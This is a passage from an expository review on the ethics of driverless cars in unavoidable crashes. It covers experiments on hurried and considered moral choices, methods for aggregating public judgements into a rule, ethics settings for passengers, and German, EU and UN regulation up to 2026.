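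In traffic dilemmas, virtual reality seems to change people's responses little. *How does the method change what we measure* compares it with written descriptions in two studies and finds only minor shifts. The difference was much larger in a footbridge experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, where 70% of participants pushed the man in virtual reality, while only 10% of those who read about the case said they would. Surveys may therefore predict fairly well what people would do when driving, but poorly what they would do when they have to push someone themselves.

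Almost all of this work is about who gets hurt. Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and colleagues have instead studied low-stakes traffic situations, varying the driver's character, whether the driver follows the rules, and the outcome. In a 2025 survey, all three affected how acceptable philosophers found the driving. The Moral Machine varied the outcome and whether the pedestrians were breaking the law, but not how well anyone had been driving.

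### Fast and slow moral judgement

Most of these participants could take as long as they liked to decide, but a driver can't. Joshua Greene, the psychologist behind the trapdoor experiment, proposed an influential theory that two mental processes compete when people make moral judgements. One is fast and emotional, and makes people reluctant to break rules such as the rule against killing. The other is slow and deliberate, and adds up the consequences. If the theory is right, people with little time, such as drivers, should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

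*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2011 experiment by Suter and Hertwig, who gave some people eight seconds to respond to moral dilemmas and made others think for three minutes. In cases like the footbridge dilemma, the hurried group was less willing to sacrifice one person to save more people.

But Greene's theory does not easily explain the virtual footbridge results. Participants' heart rates rose more when they acted in virtual reality than when they read about the case. According to the theory, this stronger emotion should have made them less willing to push, yet far more of them pushed. The psychologist Fiery Cushman's version of the theory fits the results better. It distinguishes between the value people attach to an action, such as pushing, and the value they attach to its outcome. Seeing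 five people about to die may draw attention to the outcome. Later experimenters tested this explanation by making the deaths more vivid, but found no clear difference. The evidence on emotion is also mixed. One virtual trolley experiment linked stronger arousal with less willingness to sacrifice one person for five, while another linked it with more.

### Five seconds to choose

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of time pressure using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In their first study, a car had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. Participants imagined themselves as the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either five or thirty seconds to choose. Those given five seconds chose to kill the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those given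 thirty.

The size of that gap is doubtful. The survey software could not enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues dropped anyone in the hurried group who took more than about seven seconds and anyone in the unhurried group who took less, a total of 198 of 807 people. This removed the people in the unhurried group who answered on first reaction, which could have made the two groups look more different than they were.

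The gap between hurried and unhurried people was widest in a later study with two passengers and one pedestrian. Among participants who imagined being the pedestrian, 4.3% of those who were hurried chose the pedestrian's death, compared with 60% of those who were not. People with more time gave more weight to the number of lives, as Greene's theory predicts. But only 286 people in six groups remained after the exclusions, so each percentage is based on about 48 people.

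A seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, avoided the problem. The software enforced limits of five and sixty seconds, and all 128 participants stayed in the analysis. Each made 84 choices between groups of different sizes. When participants imagined themselves as observers, they chose to kill the pedestrians 38.8% of the time under the five-second limit and 49.6% under the sixty-second limit. When they imagined themselves as passengers, they did so 54.9% and 57.9% of the time. Participants still spared pedestrians more often under time pressure, but time pressure mattered less than their imagined role or the facts of the case. It cut the odds of killing the pedestrians by about 30%, whereas having four passengers instead of one multiplied those odds by 4.6, and having the pedestrians cross on red multiplied them by 3.6.

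Frank and colleagues think the hurried participants were following a rule against harming innocent pedestrians, which Americans learn when they are young. That is plausible, but it is less clear that hurried people stop considering how many lives are at stake. Choices with one person on each side can't show this. In the laboratory, the larger group could be on either side, so a general preference for saving pedestrians doesn't show that numbers mattered less.

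### One second to steer

Five seconds is still far longer than a car has in the emergencies described earlier. Sütfeld and colleagues tested shorter times, giving 105 people in a virtual car either four seconds or one second to choose between two lanes. Objects, animals or people blocked both lanes, except in some trials where one lane was empty and hitting anything was plainly a mistake. People made that mistake 2.8% of the time with four seconds and 12% with one second.

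Somebody steering blindly would hit the obstacle half the time, so the 12% error rate in the fast trials suggests that people were in effect guessing in about 24% of them, compared with under 6% of the slow trials. Sütfeld and colleagues also fitted a model that gives each obstacle a single value and predicts that people will usually save the more valuable one. It correctly predicted 91.6% of the slow choices but only 80.8% of the fast ones. They could not tell whether time pressure had made people's values less definite or merely caused more steering errors.

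One result runs against the theory of fast and slow judgement, in which speed brings out simple rules against doing harm. When people had four seconds, they were slightly reluctant to change lanes if the two obstacles were of similar value, as if they preferred not to intervene. Under the theory, this reluctance should have grown when they had only one second, but it vanished.

In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of an automated car and could make it change lanes. Five pedestrians appeared one, two or three seconds before impact, either in the car's path or in the other lane. Half the time, a single pedestrian stood in the opposite lane from the five. Participants generally avoided the five, but were more likely to swerve into them when they had only one second to react. The study describes this as a violation of utilitarian ethics, the view that one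 should do the most good overall, but none of the other principles in the previous section tells a driver to swerve into five people either. The most likely explanation is that participants didn't take in the scene before they pressed the button.

A driving simulator study in Pucci and Gagliardi's review supports the same conclusion. Its 32 drivers had two seconds to respond in poor visibility. 43% hit one pedestrian to avoid hitting five, and only 62.5% avoided the five when they could steer into an empty space instead.

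| Task | Hurried | Unhurried | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the footbridge | 8 s | 3 min | less willing to sacrifice one for several |
| Pictures online, one passenger or one pedestrian | 5 s | 30 s | killed the pedestrian in 21.5% of choices, not 36.5% |
| Pictures in a laboratory, as observer | 5 s | 60 s | killed the pedestrians in 38.8% of choices, not 49.6% |
| Virtual driving, two lanes | 1 s | 4 s | errors rose from 2.8% to 12% |
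| Videos of an automated car | 1 s | 2 or 3 s | more likely to veer into five people |

"Hurried" means a different length of time in almost every row. The unhurried drivers in virtual reality had half as much time as the hurried people in Suter and Hertwig's experiment. Extra time seems to change what people prefer when they have tens of seconds or minutes, but the main effect of having less than about two seconds is that they fail to act on their preferences.

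### Hurried or considered choices?

If designers want a car to reflect human judgement, they have to decide whether to copy what people do in a hurry or what they say after some thought.

One argument for basing a car's ethics on hurried choices is that moral judgement depends on circumstances. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that designers should use "human decisions made in the same context", and in a crash that context includes having almost no time. Choices made at the wheel may also be more honest than answers given to a researcher. Drivers who had to hit either a man or a woman hit the man in four of five cases when they had four seconds, but in three of seven when they had one. Sütfeld and colleagues suspect that drivers with more time did what they thought looked good, though twelve cases are too few to establish that. A more practical argument is that pedestrians expect drivers to try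 to avoid them, so a car that does the same is easier to predict than one programmed on the considered judgement that its two passengers matter more.

A car trained on drivers' hurried choices needn't copy their random mistakes, such as steering into a crowd. From thousands of these choices, a model can learn what people were usually trying to do and leave out the random mistakes, much as an average smooths out measurement errors. But it can't leave out a mistake that most people make in the same direction.

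A better argument for considered choices is that the car's designers have time to make them, unlike a driver in an emergency. Considered judgements, unlike reflexes, also come with reasons that other people can examine. If someone says that a car should protect a child, we can ask whether it should still do so when its sensors can barely tell a child from a short adult. Sütfeld and colleagues themselves conclude that an algorithm's decision can be largely preferable to a person's under great time pressure.

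Considered choices seem the better standard, but these experiments have hardly measured them. In thirty seconds, participants can count the people in a picture, but they can't get rid of cruder influences on their choice. In another of Frank and colleagues' studies, which had no time limit, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would choose to kill the pedestrian instead of the passenger, even though the passenger wasn't driving in either picture. None of these experimenters made people think for longer than three minutes, and participants thought alone, without having to defend their answers to someone who disagreed.

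## From many judgements to one agreed norm

Even if researchers knew what everybody thought after careful reflection, they would have millions of different answers, but a fleet of cars needs one rule. Proposals for turning those answers into a rule range from counting them like votes to letting each passenger choose a setting.

### A million models and one average

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine to build a program that could choose for a car. The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many women, boys or dogs would die and whether they are crossing legally. For each visitor, it estimates a weight for each number. It scores an outcome by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

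People aren't perfectly consistent, so the program treats every choice as partly random. If one outcome scores *d* points more than another, the visitor picks it with probability Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 84% when *d* is one and 98% when *d* is two. The program searches for the weights that make the visitor's choices most probable, then averages everyone's weights into a single set.

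All of this happens in advance, so in an emergency the car only has to score the available options with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score, which a computer can do almost instantly. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this method for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here. If a rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support, it places the option with the highest average score first, or at least ties it for first. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. A follow-up, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), also finds that models of this kind have many efficient rules, all of which select the same option.

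To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared their program with a slower one that sampled the individual models and held a vote. The two programs chose the same option in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. The average is therefore a good substitute for the individual models, but the test did not show how well those models represent people. Visitors made about 14 choices each, fewer than the number of weights the program had to estimate for each of them. In a simulation with artificial voters and only ten weights, the program picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Later researchers improved the models by assuming that visitors resemble one another, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights.

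More data would not fix the choice of inputs. The program gives weight to sex and profession because the website included them, and it takes no account of probabilities or degrees of injury, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore couldn't handle the case of the pedestrian and the three cyclists, which depends on probabilities.

### Minorities, exaggeration and circles

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, each of which agrees internally, and found that the smaller group always wins a smaller share of the disputes than its share of the population. The more often the groups disagree, the smaller the share it wins. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only 13% if they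 disagree about five cases in six. The minority would do even worse if people voted on each case separately, because the majority would then win every dispute.

These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. Someone who can roughly predict the average can pull it towards their own view by reporting a more extreme one. Feffer and colleagues prove that if both groups do this, either the result never settles or the majority wins every dispute. They argue that this requires no coordination, because each person gains by exaggerating on their own. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no reason to exaggerate, because their answers did not control any cars, but they would have one if a regulator announced that it would use their answers to set the rule.

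Feffer and colleagues discuss two replacements for the average. The first, taking the median of each weight, stops a lone voter from gaining by lying, but in their two-group model it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second is to draw one person at random and use that person's weights for everyone. Nobody then has a reason to lie, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of setting the rule. This resembles Taurek's coin toss, but it chooses a rule instead of a victim. Economists have mostly found random selection unattractive because it leaves so much to chance, and it would probably be hard for a transport minister to defend after a crash.

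People could instead vote on the rules directly, but that leads to a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose that three groups of equal size rank three of the principles from the cyclists' case like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | least total harm | no redirected harm | smallest greatest risk |
| Group B | no redirected harm | smallest greatest risk | least total harm |
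| Group C | smallest greatest risk | least total harm | no redirected harm |

Groups A and C prefer least total harm over no redirected harm. Groups A and B prefer no redirected harm over smallest greatest risk. But groups B and C prefer smallest greatest risk over least total harm, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever rule is in force, two thirds of the voters prefer one of the others. If a committee votes between two of the rules and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

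Noothigattu and colleagues' program cannot rank options in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because it gives each option a single score. The scores depend on the strength of people's preferences, which the program has to infer from their clicks. A visitor who chooses consistently gets larger weights in the model than one who wavers, and so has more influence on the average. Wavering may be a sensible response to a hard case, so it is an odd reason to give someone less influence.

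### Screening opinions before using them

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine's findings "useless" for deciding whom a car should spare. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject both this view and the opposite one, that cars should simply do what most people want. Majorities have held terrible views about women, race and religion. But ethical theories contradict each other, and they rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also swayed by how a question is worded.

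Their method adapts Rawls's idea of "reflective equilibrium", a state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases support each other. A person reaches it by repeatedly adjusting both. In the collective version, policymakers start from the public's judgements instead of their own and try to find a policy without settling which ethical theory is true.

1. Researchers collect public attitudes and screen them. They discard answers that depend on the wording or order of the questions, or on passing moods. They check that participants understood the case, had time to think and represent the whole population.
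2. Where they can, they compare what people say with what people do. Savulescu and colleagues' example is that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of those who receive one do so.
3. Citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the issue, which helps to clarify what people mean and where their values conflict.
4. Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public test the surviving attitudes against several serious ethical theories and existing guidelines.
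5. The resulting policy goes to the ordinary democratic process. Once cars are in use, someone audits their decisions to see whether they make ethical sense.

The fourth step determines how much public opinion counts. If an attitude conflicts with nearly all reasonable theories, policymakers drop it, however popular it is. If it fits several theories, there is a strong case for making it policy. Public attitudes should count most where the theories conflict, since no expert can claim to have the answer there. But Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set method for handling a popular attitude that fits some theories and conflicts with others.

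They try the method on the Moral Machine using three theories: utilitarianism, a Kantian view based on equal dignity, and a contractualist one that asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. All three reject sparing women over men, so that preference goes. Utilitarianism and contractualism both favour saving more people, as the public does, so that one stays. Age is harder. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but that tossing a coin might be right between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. (Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by age.)

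Screening is the most valuable part of the method, but here it was too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's answers as robust, partly because the sample was so large and partly because people gave similar answers whether they saw pictures or text. Neither fact resolves the earlier objections that participants were self-selected and could not choose to treat people equally. A proper screen would have caught both problems. They don't affect the conclusion about sex, because the theories reject that preference anyway, but a rule about age would rest on the flawed answers.

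Counting theories is also less neutral than it sounds, because choosing which version of a theory to include partly determines the rule. Savulescu and colleagues' version of contractualism favours saving the larger number, as Harsanyi would, whereas Leben's favours swerving into the cyclists.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Himmelreich and Keeling disagreed about whether a rule for driverless cars needs a political compromise or a moral justification. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, think it needs both. Driverless cars can kill or injure people, so the state has to regulate them, and it owes its citizens a justification they can accept. Many citizens hold religious and philosophical views that are reasonable but incompatible. A rule that depends on one of these views, such as utilitarianism, gives citizens who reject that view no reason to obey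 except force.

Their alternative, which also comes from Rawls, is to start from an "overlapping consensus", the moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share even if they hold them for different reasons. A Christian and a utilitarian may both believe that people have a right to move around freely and that nobody may impose serious health risks on others. The next step is to collect every shared commitment that bears on the problem and look for ways to fit them together. These two conflict because all driving imposes some risk, so at least one has to give way in some cases. Any commitment can be revised. Citizens should adopt the most plausible of the resulting systems and revise it if they learn something new.

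Brändle and Schmidt defend this procedure mainly on two grounds. First, a rule that citizens accept for their own moral reasons will survive a change of government, whereas a bargain between interest groups lasts only until the balance of power shifts. Engineers also need this stability because they design cars years ahead. Second, the procedure respects people's political autonomy, since they live under rules they could have arrived at themselves.

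Savulescu and colleagues let utilitarians and Kantians argue from their own theories and then look for agreement between the conclusions, whereas Brändle and Schmidt admit a premise only if everybody shares it or shared commitments support it. That protects minorities better than averaging does, but it leaves fewer premises to reason from. The left turn across oncoming traffic, an example from Himmelreich's (2020) *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, illustrates this limit. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but the risks add up across a fleet. A company deciding whether its cars should make such turns can conclude from shared commitments to safety and mobility that both matter, but not how many minutes of detour are justified to avoid one injury.

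Brändle and Schmidt accept that some societies may have too little in common to settle such questions, and that anyone can be mistaken about what their fellow citizens believe or how much weight they give it. They call for empirical research on these points. The Moral Machine would be a poor tool for this because it recorded people's choices but not their reasons. Someone also has to decide who counts as a reasonable citizen, and the people excluded are unlikely to think that decision is justified.

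### Asking the people affected

Voting models seem to work better with a small group who know the subject. Some of Noothigattu's co-authors helped 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, decide which of several hundred organisations should get each donation of food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The system combined their preferences with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

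A kidney-exchange project used public opinion more narrowly, only to break ties between plans that matched equally many patients with donors. Its researchers asked 289 people online to compare eight types of patient. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that turning such answers into weights can mislead. People may prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten without considering the young patient nine times as valuable.

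Both projects had a manageable list of options. A charity can also identify the people its deliveries affect, but driverless cars affect almost everyone who uses a street, and the result may depend on how many cyclists, bus passengers or blind pedestrians are invited. A road panel could still take as much time as the charity did. Each member would see many cases, including some that involve risks rather than certain deaths, and members could question one another before the final vote.

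Survey researchers can at least ask a representative group more realistic questions. Krügel showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of traffic situations and recorded how they wanted an automated vehicle to drive. They wanted it to consider more than the chance of a collision, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This result is more encouraging than that of Bonnefon and colleagues, who asked about certain death.

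Another approach is to combine the stakeholders' arguments instead of their votes. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes software that holds a set of norms from each stakeholder and works out which arguments defeat which. Its example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. Under the parents' norms, the home should alert them and not the police. The manufacturer's norms favour customers' privacy unless the law requires a report, and under the legal norms the home should call the police.

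The software finds two consistent sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, it needs a ranking of the values behind the arguments, and in the example legality comes first. With that ranking, the house calls the police under one method of comparing the sets, but the sets tie under another. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the ranking, which is what the parents and the police would argue about. But unlike an average of a million people's weights, the software can show which argument won and why.

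### A knob for the passenger

Perhaps society doesn't need to agree on one norm. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that lets passengers choose whose lives their car prioritises in an unavoidable crash. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it sacrifices others to save its passengers, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths.

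Because real crashes involve probabilities, they also describe a continuous version. The passenger gives their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the remainder. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The car chooses the lower score, so it swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would hit the pedestrian, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

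Contissa and colleagues see a legal advantage in the knob. A passenger who makes the choice is responsible for it, but because their own life is at stake, they may be able to plead necessity where a programmer could not. However, the passenger turning the knob is under no more duress than the programmer, so Wörner's objection seems to apply to both.

The knob could also permit extremely selfish settings. A passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to themselves. Contissa and colleagues would have the law limit how selfish a setting can be and hold manufacturers liable for knobs that exceed the limit. They also expect insurers to charge selfish passengers more. But legislators would then have to agree on the limit, which again requires a shared norm. The knob also wouldn't help in the cyclists' case,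 where the passenger is safe either way. In such cases, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths, whatever setting the passenger chose.

### Johanna's choice

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would leave everyone worse off, even by each person's own standards, and that all cars should therefore be required to minimise harm. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone would do better if nobody acted selfishly.

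Pan (2022), a student presentation in *Autonomous cars*, summarises the example of three people in two cars, with one person in one car and two in the other. Johanna is equally likely to be any of the three. To fill in all four combinations of settings, suppose that the people in one car must die and that each car is equally likely to make the decision. The table gives Johanna's risk of death first, then the risk to a person in the other car.

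| | Other car minimises deaths | Other car protects its own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimises deaths** | 33%, 33% | 67%, 17% |
| **Johanna's car protects its own passengers** | 17%, 67% | 50%, 50% |

If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone always dies, and Johanna has a one in three chance of being that person. If both are selfish, she dies whenever the other car decides, which is half the time. If only her car is selfish, she dies only when the other car decides and she is alone. Her risk is then a half times a third, or one in six.

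Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the other car does. The same is true for everyone else, so they all choose it and each face a 50% chance of dying instead of 33%. On average, 1.5 people die instead of one. A mandatory setting removes the temptation to choose selfishly. Savulescu and colleagues agree that governments should not leave the choice to buyers, and would allow governments to encourage or even compel people to use the more ethical car.

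The argument is sound for Johanna, but it depends on her being equally likely to be in any seat. Somebody who always commutes alone would certainly die in this example if both cars minimised deaths, but would have an even chance of surviving if both were selfish. That commuter doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma and has a selfish reason to vote against the mandatory rule. Pedestrians have the opposite interest, because they have no car whose settings they can choose and other people's selfish settings can only hurt them. This is probably a better argument for a mandatory rule than the one about Johanna.

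Like Bonnefon and colleagues, Contissa and colleagues worry that a compulsory impartial setting could put people off driverless cars. Charging higher insurance premiums for selfish settings would be gentler than a mandate, and would make people who choose them pay for some of the danger they pass on to others. But a premium that a banker wouldn't notice could force a cleaner to choose the altruistic setting, and the cars would then protect the rich more than the poor.

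*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings on utilitarian and duty-based grounds, and concludes that cars should have none. This doesn't seem to avoid the problem. A car without a setting still has to pass a cyclist at some distance, and as Krügel points out, a simple rule such as braking doesn't remove the ethical questions.

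## What the law now requires and what it leaves open

Lawmakers have settled a few of these disputes. In the European Union, carmakers cannot get approval for a driverless car designed to save the young before the old, or to put its passengers' lives ahead of other people's. The second rule would bar the egoistic setting on Contissa and colleagues' knob. But EU law gives no clear answer about the pedestrian and the three cyclists. Much of its wording comes from Germany, where an official commission had decided that some of these choices could not be written down in advance.

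### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed an Ethics Commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. In 2017 the commission published twenty rules for automated driving, three of which concern unavoidable accidents.

Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. If a car can avoid injuring somebody by wrecking a parked van, it should wreck the van. The rule is easy to accept when both outcomes are certain, but it doesn't help with Russell and colleagues' question about how to weigh a small chance of injury against almost certain, expensive damage.

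Rule 8 covers choices between one life and another. The commission thought these choices depend too much on the situation, including how the people in it behave, for anyone to standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may still find the driver not culpable. The court decides this afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission did not believe programmers could turn such a decision into a general instruction.

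Rule 9 bans any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and bans offsetting victims against one another. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also forbids those who help create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, since a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person instead of three. The commission answered that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk equally for every road user, it is beforehand in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. This is close to Harsanyi's argument and has the same weakness as the argument about Johanna's car. Somebody who always cycles alone gains less from such a program than somebody who rides with a club, and may even be worse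 off.

The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many it can save. They recommended further study.

### Lives against lives

The ban on offsetting victims has a constitutional background. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister to have the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner if nothing else could stop the hijackers from using it to kill people on the ground. In February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power. It held that killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be using them merely as a means to save others.

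The court also held that the constitution protects a human life regardless of how long it is likely to last, and so rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. It dismissed as an unrealistic fiction the claim that anyone who boards a plane accepts the danger of a hijacking. The judges doubted that ministers would know enough about what was happening on board to be sure that shooting was necessary. They saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers in it, since the attackers had created the danger themselves.

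If this reasoning applies to cars, a law requiring them to kill one person to save five would probably be unconstitutional in Germany. But the two situations differ. The minister would be condemning the people in a particular plane, whereas a programmer doesn't know who will be in the road. The state would also be shooting down the plane itself, while a car's software is written by a private company and only approved by the state. And people on a street are often all in danger already. This last difference may matter most, because steering from five endangered people towards a sixth who is also in the car's path is not much like shooting down an airliner, though steering onto the pavement is closer.

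### From twenty rules to one paragraph

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Its second paragraph requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, the system must not give any of them extra weight based on people's personal characteristics.

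The legislature enacted rule 7 and the first part of rule 9, but left out the parts on offsetting victims, on reducing the number of injuries, and on people who are not involved. Under this paragraph of the law, a car does not have to count people, but it may, because the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it.

The same paragraph also requires a vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop if it can continue its journey only by breaking traffic law. This is sensible when a lorry is unloading across the lane, but much less so when an oncoming van has drifted into the lane and the free space is beyond a solid white line, unless the duty to prevent harm takes precedence.

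The European Commission adopted similar wording in 2022, in Annex II of its regulation on approving driverless vehicles. When every alternative puts human life at risk, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The annex also gives the protection of human life the highest priority, and it has a clause that the German act lacks, which forbids the car to prioritize protecting people inside it over people outside.

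This clause rules out Christoph von Hugo's plan for Mercedes and any setting that weights a passenger's life at 0.6 and a pedestrian's at 0.4. But it does not forbid a car to rank its passengers below people outside, so the altruistic setting and equal weighting both appear to be lawful.

| | Ethics Commission (2017) | Road Traffic Act (2021) | EU Annex II (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or property | person first | person first | highest priority to human life |
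| Personal features | no distinction | no weighting | no weighting |
| Passenger or person outside | nobody who helps create the risk may sacrifice the uninvolved | no specific rule | people outside may not rank below people inside |
| One person or several | no offsetting, but reducing total injuries may be justifiable | no specific rule | no specific rule |

Two clauses of Annex II are hard to reconcile. A car may not weight lives by personal characteristics, but its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are. The car can treat a cyclist as more vulnerable than somebody in a van, because riding a bicycle is not a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense. Age, however, is a personal characteristic that also affects vulnerability. A frail 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 30-year-old at the same impact speed, so a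 car that estimated injuries accurately would steer away from the older person. It would be using age, though only to predict harm and not to rank the value of lives. A strict reading of the ban would require the car to ignore age even though age improves its predictions. A looser reading would allow age in the injury estimate, and would therefore allow some of the preferences that the Ethics Commission wanted to exclude.

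### When a car may hit nobody

The European Commission did not change these clauses when it amended the regulation in March 2026. Apart from the new definitions, the main change concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Until then, carmakers could sell driverless vehicles in the EU only under a small-series scheme, with no more than 1,500 registrations per type each year. The amendment prepares for lifting that limit, starting with valet parking, and adds safety requirements in return.

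Under one unusually strict requirement, a car that is parking itself must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in, crossing or cutting into its path. The regulation ordinarily excuses a collision when somebody appears too late for the car to stop, but this exception doesn't apply when the car is parking itself.

No manufacturer can keep such a promise at every speed, however good its software. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 6 metres to stop at the 30 km/h limit and about 1 metre at 10 km/h. If a child can run out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the manufacturer can obey the rule only by choosing a lower speed. The rule therefore has much the same effect as Kuipers's advice to slow down before the dilemma arises. This works in a car park, where nobody minds taking an extra minute to park, but on a main road the same rule would bring traffic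 almost to a halt.

Even this rule leaves the manufacturer some discretion. The car must keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. A crawling toddler is a vulnerable road user even if the sensors can't detect one, so the protection the rule provides depends a good deal on how demanding the approval authority is.

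### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, with different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

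Regulation 185 is not yet law. Under the notification the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of the agreement's members object by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it will take effect that day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation was expected to take effect about a month after the June vote, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which fits the notification. Enough objections to block the regulation seem unlikely. Delegates from the EU, Britain, Japan and several other members welcomed the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record kept by a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

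The global technical regulation needs no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind anyone directly. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written reasons if it finds that it can't, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. China's delegate reported that her country was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

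Both texts cover more than robotaxis. They start at Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At that level, a person can stop watching the road on a motorway but has to take over when the system signals.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the main duties in the draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the automated driving system (ADS) must aim to reduce its severity. Later changes appear to have been modest. The final edits listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mostly concern numbering, fallback requirements and data recording.

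Neither duty specifies whom to protect, but together they may favour the cyclists. If the car brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian who stepped into the road, the pedestrian has arguably caused the collision. If the car swerves into the cyclists, its own driving behaviour causes the collision. On that reading, the car should brake even when swerving would cause less total harm. The word "cause" would then lead to much the same result as Thomson's later view, although the drafters were probably not thinking about tram cases when they wrote this technical document.

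A lawyer for the pedestrian could challenge this reading by arguing that swerving reduces severity, which the second duty requires. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, notes that the draft describes causation as complicated. It objects mainly that the ban is absolute, even though sensors can be blocked, people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. The Alliance would replace the ban with a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. Carmakers could meet that duty more easily, but the cyclists would lose whatever protection the word "cause" gives them.

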